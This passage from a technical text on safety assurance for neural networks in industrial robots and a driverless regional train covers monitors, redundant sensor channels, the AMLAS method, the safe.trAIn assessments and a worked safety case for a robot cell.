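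Another option is to fix the processor, the software library and the order of every operation, and have the verifier follow exactly the same steps. Szász and colleagues expect that sound proofs will need strong assumptions of this kind. But some operations are hard to make repeatable. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found one on AMD hardware that gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs with the same input. Reproducible libraries exist, but according to *TAO* (2025) they run more slowly and take more engineering effort. The makers would also have to recheck the proof after every library update, including urgent security fixes.

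Integer arithmetic avoids most of this, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding and so gives the same result in any order. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers. Changing only the calculation library on one of them altered the 32-bit output for all 1,000 test images, although the predicted classes stayed the same. The 8-bit integer version gave identical outputs on every computer and with both libraries. This does not hold for all processors, because some Intel-type chips cut off large intermediate sums. Developers also have to accept the errors from compression, and exact verification of quantised networks is slow.

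Engineers could in principle verify the finished program code, as they do for some conventional software. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight verification tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11 per cent, wrong on 3 per cent and returned no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

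For the robot cell, 8-bit integers on a fixed ARM processor are probably the best choice. The makers can then run their tests and proofs on the version that customers will receive.

### The camera, the clock and wear

A camera's built-in processor alters what the sensor measures by adjusting exposure, colour and contrast, removing noise and rounding the result. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied these steps for simulated robots that act on camera images and found that exposure mattered most. With standard processing, one control model completed 97 per cent of its tasks in normal light, 60 per cent in low light and 4 per cent in extremely low light. Two other models fell to 7 and 0 per cent in the darkest setting. A camera update that makes images look better to people could therefore invalidate the robot cell's tests, even if the network is unchanged.

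Late answers also cause missed stops. Suppose the arm takes 120 milliseconds to brake, which leaves 180 of the permitted 300 for everything else. Even if the computer responds in 60 milliseconds on average, it might take more than 180 in one entry out of 100,000, perhaps because it has overheated. Late stops alone would then amount to ten per million entries, more than eight times the network's allowance of 1.2. Published speeds give little indication of these rare delays. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) found that nearly all the studies it reviewed gave an average or median without any measure of spread. The makers need to record the longest delays on a hot, busy computer and add a separate timer that stops the arm if no fresh answer arrives in time.

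Wear changes the system more slowly. Lenses get scratched, lamps dim, brackets work loose and fans clog. Every morning, the cell can photograph the test chart behind its opening and measure the chart's contrast, brightness and position. It should compare them with the values from the day of approval, because a comparison with the day before would miss a slow decline.

### Safe use of an imperfect network

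None of these precautions makes the network good enough for SIL 2, so the rest of the system has to tolerate its errors. Engineers can arrange this in several ways.

An independent safety channel has its own sensor, logic and connection to the switches that cut the power. The In Compliance Magazine article *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* mentions laser scanners, light curtains and speed limits as the usual measures where people and robots work without a full fence. The sensor should also work on a different physical principle. A laser scanner measures distance with its own light, so darkness and printed faces do not affect it the way they might affect a camera.

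A fallback takes over when the main function fails or can't be trusted. In the robot cell, the fallback is to stop, which is simple enough for engineers to verify completely. Stopping isn't safe in every system. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a chemical reactor may need cooling after its network fails, so the reactor's fallback has to be a conventional controller.

The system also needs a way to determine when to use the fallback. A runtime monitor can check whether an image is too dark, whether it resembles the training data, or whether the network is likely to be wrong about it.

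### The architecture for Hitachi's robots

Fraunhofer IKS combined several such measures in a project for Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that moved a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the workspace in different ways. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning planned the arm's path, but this training does not guarantee that a planned movement is safe.

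The team started from a list of general AI risks, worked out which applied and chose a countermeasure for each. Some measures protect the planner, some monitor it and some check its results. Together they form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the network, an arrangement based on the architectural measures in ISO/IEC TR 5469. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), the German version of the project description, the work took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

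The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the task completed. Each measure improved safety, and combining them all improved it more than any one alone, so they apparently caught different mistakes. The envelope also interrupted some movements that the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

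The institute has published neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so nobody outside the project can judge that trade-off. Even 10,000 safe scenarios out of 10,000 would support an upper limit of only about 300 failures per million, and the robot cell may have no more than 2.4. The simulation is good evidence that layers of protection help, but it can't establish a SIL. A factory version would also have to find the worker with real sensors. If the planner and the checks used the same camera, neither would detect a worker the camera missed.

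The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) puts more emphasis on separate monitoring. Maakindustrie's *Cognitive robotics and new safety technologies for human-robot collaboration* explains that there is currently no way to assure AI-generated robot movements under the safety standards. The institute therefore developed PARU, which monitors the workspace with projectors and cameras, regardless of what movements the AI has planned.

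### What a second channel gains

The simplest solution for the robot cell is a certified laser scanner that meets SIL 2 by itself. Where no such sensor fits, the makers can combine two weaker channels. Suppose they add a distance sensor that misses one entry in 1,000, and either the sensor or the network can stop the arm. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss a person is the product of their separate probabilities. The network may then miss 1.2 people in 1,000, a thousand times as many as before, and the system will still stay within 1.2 missed stops per million entries. The makers could check the network's new limit with a few thousand entries without a miss, instead of 2.5 million.

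The gain depends on independence. A film of dust can cover the camera and the sensor. Both can lose power, or a technician can switch both off for cleaning and forget to switch them back on. A worker behind a large box is hidden from both, and very dark cloth reflects little laser light as well as being hard to see against a dark cabinet. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures. Let pₙ and pₛ be the probabilities that the network and the sensor miss a person, and let β be the share of the network's misses whose cause also disables the sensor. Then

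P(both miss) = pₙ · (β + (1 − β) · pₛ).

The table shows missed stops per million entries for a sensor that otherwise misses one entry in 1,000. The last column uses the network failure rate that a year of faultless running in ten cells could support.

| Share of common causes (β) | Network misses 1 in 1,000 | Network misses 1 in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.92 |
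| 10% | 101 | 8.4 |

With the weaker network, if one miss in 100 has a common cause, the result rises to nine times the allowance. A better sensor would barely help, because even one that never failed on its own would lower the figure only from 11 to 10.

Replacing the distance sensor with a second camera and network would probably make β much larger. Liu and colleagues tested three robot models, and the performance of all three collapsed in the same darkness.

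Measuring β directly is slow because, to show that it is below 1 per cent, the makers would need about 300 network misses in which the sensor detected the person every time. At one miss in 1,000 entries, that takes about 300,000 entries. Staging situations in which the network is known to fail, and checking whether the sensor detects the person, is quicker. These trials can't reveal common causes that nobody has thought of, so engineers also have to trace the power, wiring, mounting and maintenance of both channels.

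### Monitors and false stops

Many monitors rely on the network's own confidence, which works badly when the detector misses a person. As *TRIM* (2026) points out, a detector that misses an object may produce no detection, so there is no confidence score to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor specifically to predict missed people. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose model, because the detector's values can look normal when it is wrong.

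A monitor's performance also depends on the kind of image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a camera-based system that helps aircraft land. On 2,212 normal images, a monitor that predicted the network's errors improved safety about as much as the others and rejected far fewer usable images, but it was much less effective on corrupted images. The study recommends removing unfamiliar images first and using the error predictor on the rest, although each extra monitor reduced the system's availability.

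An attacker who can search for a pattern that makes the network output "empty" can also search for one that does so without triggering the monitor. The makers' testers should therefore attack the network and the monitor together. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network also shares many causes of failure with it, so the makers shouldn't count it as an independent channel in their calculation.

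False stops limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The robot cell's camera takes 20 images a second, or about 1.7 million a day, and the requirement allows one unnecessary stop a day. A monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 10,000 would reject about 170 a day. Some of these would come close together and cause a single stop, but there would still be far too many stops. Waiting for several rejected images in a row reduces false stops but uses up time the arm needs for braking. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sensibly evaluates monitors by both the safety they add and the unnecessary interventions they cause.

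### Whether robustness then adds any safety

A safety engineer might object that the network's robustness does not matter once the safety claim rests on a conventional channel, because the network would then only keep the robot working for more of the day.

This is correct for the simplest form of the robot cell. With a certified scanner across the opening, the SIL 2 claim would not depend on the network. Its makers should then present robustness as a production advantage, leave it out of the safety calculation, and ask whether they need the network at all.

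If the network is allowed to override the scanner to let driverless carts through, safety then depends on the network's robustness, however good the scanner is. A pattern that makes a person look like a cart to the network would remove that person's protection.

It also matters where the second channel is too weak to meet the target alone. In the table, with 1 per cent common causes, the better network reduces missed stops from 11 per million to 0.92, which is within the allowance. Some tasks, such as finding a glider in the sky, have no conventional alternative.

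### After an update, a new camera or a drift alarm

Engineers need to decide before delivery which tests each type of change will require. Otherwise they will decide when production has stopped and everybody wants to run as few tests as possible. The next table gives a reasonable minimum set of tests for the robot cell. A change may also require a new third-party assessment.

| Change | What the makers repeat |
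|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | All network tests and proofs, the search for patterns and the failure-rate estimate |
| New software library or processor | Outputs for 1,000 reference images, longest response times and the check for common causes; all network tests and proofs if any output differs |
| New camera model, lens or camera software | Tests in every operating condition, walks with printed patterns and response times |
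| Identical replacement camera, or a moved bracket | Test chart, field of view and a short series of entries |
| New workwear, lamps or layout | Description of the operating conditions, tests in the new ones and the failure-rate estimate |
| New sensor or wiring in the second channel | Function test and check for common causes |

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues repaired part of the damage from compression with an added component as small as 6 kilobytes, and they suggest sending such patches to robots over the air. In the contrast test, the patch recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost. Because the patch can change the scores for every image, it needs the same tests as a retrained network, even though small updates are the most tempting to approve with little checking.

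Comparing reference outputs takes little effort, and with integer arithmetic any difference is a warning. The makers should also record which library ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a faster library, received no error message and later found that the software had used the standard one.

A new camera can reduce accuracy even if its picture looks just as good. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), detectors trained on images from a small car's camera positions did significantly worse on images from a larger car's. Converting the old images to the new viewpoint recovered much of the loss. This could save the robot cell's makers some data collection, but they would still have to test the new camera in the doorway.

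Simulation can catch some bad updates early. All About Industries' *Fraunhofer IFF demonstrates adaptive safety logic for industrial robots* describes RoboSAPIENS, a European project that tests each change on a virtual copy of the robot before applying it to the real one. Manufacturers could then install the update in one cell first, so that any new weakness doesn't appear in every cell at once, and keep the approved version ready in case they need to go back.

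Drift means that the inputs or the network's performance gradually move away from what the makers tested. The second channel makes drift easy to notice, because every entry that the sensor detects and the network misses leaves a record. If the network normally misses one person in 1,000, a cell with 300 entries a month should record about one miss every three months. Three in a single month would happen by chance about once in 280 months, so three a month is a sensible threshold for an alarm. The alarm won't catch entries that both channels miss, so the makers still need to stage entries from time to time.

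When the alarm sounds, the cell should immediately stop relying on the network. If it has a certified scanner, it can run on that alone. Otherwise it must stop. Someone then checks the recorded images to find the cause. If the lens was dirty, it needs cleaning and a short test. If the workers the network missed were all wearing a new winter coat, the makers have to add the coat to the operating conditions and probably retrain the network, which means repeating everything in the first row of the table.

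## Writing and judging the safety case

The makers of the robot cell now have attack reports, proofs, failure-rate estimates and fallback tests. None of these alone establishes that the arm will stop often enough, so the makers have to combine them in a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a set of evidence with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

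### From a top claim to evidence

A safety case splits one claim about the whole system into smaller claims until test results, proofs or records can support each one directly. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, the strategies for splitting them, context, assumptions, justifications and evidence.

The robot cell's top claim is that the arm stops within 300 milliseconds of a person entering, with fewer than 2.4 missed stops per million entries. The makers could split this claim by cause into equipment faults, ordinary network errors and deliberate manipulation. One claim under ordinary errors might be that the network recognises people through dust. A proof for the haze formula supports this claim, assuming real dust looks the way the formula predicts. Photographs from dusty days support that assumption, but only for the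 dust in the air on those days. If the factory starts grinding a different metal, the assumption is in doubt again. The makers should record this doubt next to the claim and name the person who accepts it.

An argument can also fail when all its evidence is sound but doesn't fully support the claim. If a network recognises people in 985 of 1,000 photographs, that result supports a claim about photographs, and extending the claim to entries requires a further argument. Assessors have to check the links between evidence and claims as carefully as they check the test reports.

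### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building such an argument around a trained network comes from the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages and supplies argument templates for developers to fill in. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, the stages produce 34 pieces of safety evidence. Paterson and colleagues explain the method with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

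In Stage 1, which sets the scope, the engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful driver. They use this figure, the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement for the detector. Whatever technology it uses, the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.

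Another requirement limits false stop signs to fewer than 1 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, this still allows a false sign about every three seconds. The car is safe only if its decision software ignores isolated detections, so the safety case must include that as an assumption.

The argument addresses robustness in stage 2, which translates the requirements into terms developers can use for training and testing. AMLAS calls for at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement. In the example, the detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score lowered by missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions. It must also keep that score in rain, fog, glare and different light, and when signs are partly hidden or damaged. The levels listed for these conditions give 1,728 combinations.

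Nobody in this example tries to fool the car. A sign with a sticker might count as damaged, but nobody has to search for the most harmful sticker to meet the requirement. The robot cell's makers would have to add the patterned jacket to their requirements themselves. They should also avoid a combined score, because a network that misses people can still score well by raising few false alarms.

Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For robustness, the makers show that their images include every condition from stage 2. Stage 4 covers training. Adversarial training belongs here as a reason to expect robustness, but it is not evidence that the network achieved it.

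That evidence comes mainly in stage 5, verification, where the makers report tests in each condition, attacks and proofs. If a test reveals a weakness, under AMLAS the developers go back to revise the robustness requirement and collect more data, and they then need fresh verification images. In stage 6, deployment, they show that the installed component still meets the system's requirements. This stage includes the robot cell's walks with printed patterns, tests of the compressed network and trials of the second sensor.

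The templates prevent developers from forgetting a whole topic, but they can't show that the content is good enough. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) observes that the emergency-brake argument became huge even though the operating conditions were very restricted, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete.

### The driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn tried to write a safety case for a much harder task, running a regional train without a driver. Sixteen partners worked on it from January 2022 to March 2025, including Siemens, its train-making subsidiary Siemens Mobility, Fraunhofer, two universities, two standards organisations and three TÜV companies. Driverless metros already run on closed tracks, but a regional train can meet a person, a fallen tree or a landslide, so the project's AI had to detect people and large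 objects on the line.

The railway software standard, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The partners kept the established railway standards for the train as a whole and tried to justify the AI separately.

The driverless train project took the human driver as its reference. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from Siemens Mobility by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, cites an estimate that drivers fail in 1 per cent of cases. The project's own risk analysis also arrived at 1 per cent as the highest acceptable probability that the detector misses a dangerous obstacle, which the project partners equate with SIL 2. The robot cell has a SIL 2 target too, but may miss only 2.4 people per million, because people enter the cell ten times a day, while a train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

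The train's target is therefore far easier to test. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it, compared with 1.25 million entries for the cell. The partners calculated the failure probability as the share of real obstacles that the detector misses (1 minus recall). This is correct only if the tests count whole encounters and contain the same mix of obstacles, distances and weather as the railway.

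### How the partners built the argument

The partners collected 22 "AI safety concerns", properties of AI that can make a system unsafe. For each one, they set a goal, split it into goals specific to the train, wrote verifiable requirements, and chose measurements and countermeasures. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this process to the component that finds the track in camera images. It treats inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness as especially critical. Robustness means something different in each application. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that fog and heavy rain matter to a train but generally not to a vehicle inside a factory.

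Fraunhofer IKS led development of the safety case and used GSN to organise it. The wider strategy had five parts: a suitable development process, different types of sensors and algorithms that could compensate for each other's failures, an understanding of why the AI reached its answers, testing, and monitoring in operation.

The weakest step is turning a concern into a numerical threshold. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be impossible to determine how much a given concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to set the thresholds by judgement. A detector could meet every threshold and still miss more than 1 per cent of the people on the track.

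To gather evidence, the partners implemented 20 metrics, several of them for robustness. They changed the weather, noise and brightness in images and altered individual objects. They drove a test vehicle towards dummy people and cars on a railway site in Berlin, added computer-generated images, and ran the detector on both the real and generated data in a virtual test field. They also analysed how four components could fail. When a model changed, software updated the affected parts of the safety case. Meller and colleagues list attacks among the challenges for railway AI, but the robustness tests they describe do not include an attacker.

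Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show it had dealt with four concerns:

- the gap between synthetic and real images
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- uncertainty in the model's answers
- changes in the data during operation

They dismissed a fifth, that the meaning of the categories might change, on the grounds that people will not evolve during the life of a train. That reasoning is good when applied to people but weaker for large obstacles, because new kinds of vehicles and equipment can appear beside a railway.

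### The assessors' verdict

TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD both assessed the safety case as an exercise. In TÜV Rheinland's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) accepts that the existing railway standards still apply to the complete train. Röhrig also sees promise in the basic method for developing, testing and arguing for the system, if developers apply it more thoroughly and precisely.

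TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* states that the detector itself did not reach the required range of 600 metres. In the summary sheet for TÜV Rheinland's report, Röhrig and Walter (2025) conclude that the detector's performance in tests ruled out the intended use.

Röhrig also found much of the argument unconvincing. The partners had not adequately justified their acceptance criteria and thresholds, and the tests were too limited to show that the measured error rate would hold on a real railway. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer, depended heavily on the viewer's interpretation. The partners had considered independent detection paths but not implemented them, and it was unclear whether combining the components improved the result. Nobody had examined whether the training and testing software was reliable enough. TÜV NORD considers tool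 reliability especially important because training tools create the network's behaviour, and their errors are hard to notice in the product.

The most useful invention may be an extra chapter in the technical safety report, which the project called "Section 2½". It records uncertainties, including dangerous errors that tests have revealed but developers cannot remove without causing new ones. In a conventional system, developers would normally correct such an error, but with a neural network they may have to argue that the rest of the system makes it harmless. An assessor can judge that argument only if the report records the error.

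### What road-vehicle standards add

Car makers have more guidance than railway companies. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and describes how to develop an assurance argument. In Zeller and Schnitzer's summary, developers gather evidence in four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements the AI must meet, so developers still have to derive a pass level from the hazard. Röhrig thinks it could guide railways too, but only if developers prove separately that each measure is effective enough for the required SIL.

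UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, starts from the complete vehicle and its whole life, including maintenance. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it doesn't set a pass mark for robustness either. Its most useful addition is the safety performance indicator, a measurement taken in service that shows when a claim may no longer be true. The robot cell's drift alarm could be such an indicator, and each alarm would mean reopening the claim about ordinary use.

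### A short safety case for the robot cell

Suppose the makers submit a two-channel version, in which the network and a laser distance sensor can each stop the arm. Together they may miss 1.2 people per million entries. The results in the table are invented.

| | Covered camera | Ordinary use | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The arm stops if an opaque cover hides the whole lens | The two channels together miss fewer than 1.2 people per million entries | No clothing or printed pattern causes a missed stop |
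| Evidence | A proof for all nearly uniform images, and 300 trials with tape, paper and paint | A year in ten cells without a network miss, and a sensor that misses one person in 1,000 | A six-week search by an independent team |
| Assumption | The cover produces a nearly uniform image, which the trials confirmed | At most 1 per cent of the network's misses have a cause that also disables the sensor | None needed, because the team tested the complete cell |
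| Remaining doubt | A transparent sticker is a different case and needs its own claim | Only 60 staged trials support the assumption | None that matters, because the team found a failure |
| Result | Holds | Holds only if the assumption is true | Fails |

The first claim holds because it is narrow. The makers proved it for the version of the network that customers receive, then checked with real materials that a covered lens produces the kind of image used in the proof.

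The second depends on the assumed share of 1 per cent. If that is correct, the two channels miss about 0.92 people per million. To test it, the makers staged 60 situations in which the network fails, and the sensor detected the person every time. Even if these were a random sample, the result would rule out only shares above about 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the channels would miss 4.2 people per million, three and a half times the allowance.

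The third claim fails in week four of the search. The team prints a pattern on very dark cloth, puts the cloth on a dummy and sends the dummy through the opening five times. The network outputs "empty", the cloth reflects too little laser light for the sensor, and the arm keeps moving on three of the five passes.

This result also weakens the second claim. The factory's winter coats are dark too, so an ordinary coat might hide a worker from both channels even without a pattern. An assessor who checked each column separately could miss this and accept an assumption that another test had made doubtful.

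### Who should judge it

The assessor should not have trained the network, written the argument or promised the customer a delivery date. The makers may pay for the assessment, but the fee must not depend on the result. The assessor also needs the raw test records and the right to choose some tests.

safe.trAIn did not have this separation. TÜV Rheinland was a partner in the project, led the work on requirements for the safety case and then helped to assess the result. That is reasonable in research, and its criticism was frank. For a product approval, somebody else should check whether the requirements were right in the first place.

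Competence matters as much as independence. Röhrig found that assessing AI relies less on checking against fixed rules and more on expert judgement, so the result depends strongly on the assessor. Two competent assessors could reach different decisions about the robot cell. Each should therefore write down which doubts they accepted and why, so that a second assessor can challenge the reasons.

The faults in the next table are common or easy to make. The examples come from an imaginary file for the robot cell.

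| Fault | What the file contains | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Test data reused from training | Twelve workers appear in both sets of images | Reject the score and ask for a test with new people |
| A proof presented as an approval | "The network is certified robust" | Ask whether this means a calculation about some photographs or a decision by an accredited body about the stop function |
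| A perturbation set chosen for convenience | Every pixel may change by one brightness step | Ask what in the factory causes such a change, and where dust and jackets are covered |
| Silence on attackers | A long list of weather and lighting conditions, but no people who might interfere | Ask for the signed list of threats and treat the claim as unsupported until it arrives |
| A threshold without a reason | "Accuracy must exceed 90 per cent" | Ask for the calculation that leads from the hazard to this number |
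| A backup that exists only in the design | A diagram with two independent channels | Force the network to answer "empty" and see whether the arm stops |
| A picture used as proof | A heatmap with the worker coloured red | Accept it as help in finding errors, not as evidence that they are rare |
| Unchecked tools | No record of who tested the labelling and training software | Ask how the makers would notice an error in it |

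### Refuse, restrict or monitor

The assessor should refuse to approve the robot cell as submitted, because the makers promised that no clothing would cause a missed stop, and a dark jacket did. The makers could replace the distance sensor with a certified SIL 2 laser scanner, which has to detect very dark test objects, and submit a new argument that does not depend on the network.

Approval for restricted use is appropriate if the restriction removes the danger that the evidence does not cover. The makers could limit the arm to a speed and force that cannot injure anyone, but the safety controller has to enforce the limit, because a technician could ignore one that is only written in the manual. AutomatedTrain, the successor to the railway project safe.trAIn, involves an easier task. Its trains move to and from their parking places without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h, according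 to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways. The programme's 2026 handbook reports that TÜV Süd has assessed the project's requirements and architecture as an independent safety assessor. The project is a technical demonstration, not an approved service, but its limits show how developers can reduce what they have to prove.

An assessor can approve a system on the condition that it is monitored if problems will become visible before they injure anyone. If the certified scanner protects the workers and the network only slows the arm earlier, the cell can record every person the network misses. The approval should then state the alarm level, who must respond and when the approval expires. Monitoring would not be enough in the dark jacket case, because the first sign of trouble could be an injured worker.

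### The objection about confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases as prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

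safe.trAIn offers a milder example. In describing the TÜV assessment, Meller and colleagues write that it found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with a reservation about the prototype stage. They do not mention there that the assessors considered the detector's performance inadequate. Both statements can be true, since one concerns the method and the other the product, and a company reporting to its funder has reasons to emphasise success. But a manager who read only the developers' account could easily believe that the train was closer to approval than it was.

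Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from the people involved and would also affect a checklist, whereas a written argument at least lets an outsider see which step to challenge. Some defenders now require writers to list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one. For the robot cell, "dark cloth may hide a person from both channels" would have been an obvious defeater, and someone could have tested it with a winter coat in an afternoon, before the six-week search began.

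The reply is convincing for neural networks, because no checklist exists that could replace the argument. Haddon-Cave also wanted to improve safety cases, not abolish them. It is less certain how much defeaters help, because the evidence is mostly accident reports and case studies, and few experiments have compared reviewers who use defeaters with reviewers who don't. Until more experiments are done, a simple precaution is for the assessor to have someone who has not read the safety case spend a day trying to get a dummy past the sensors.
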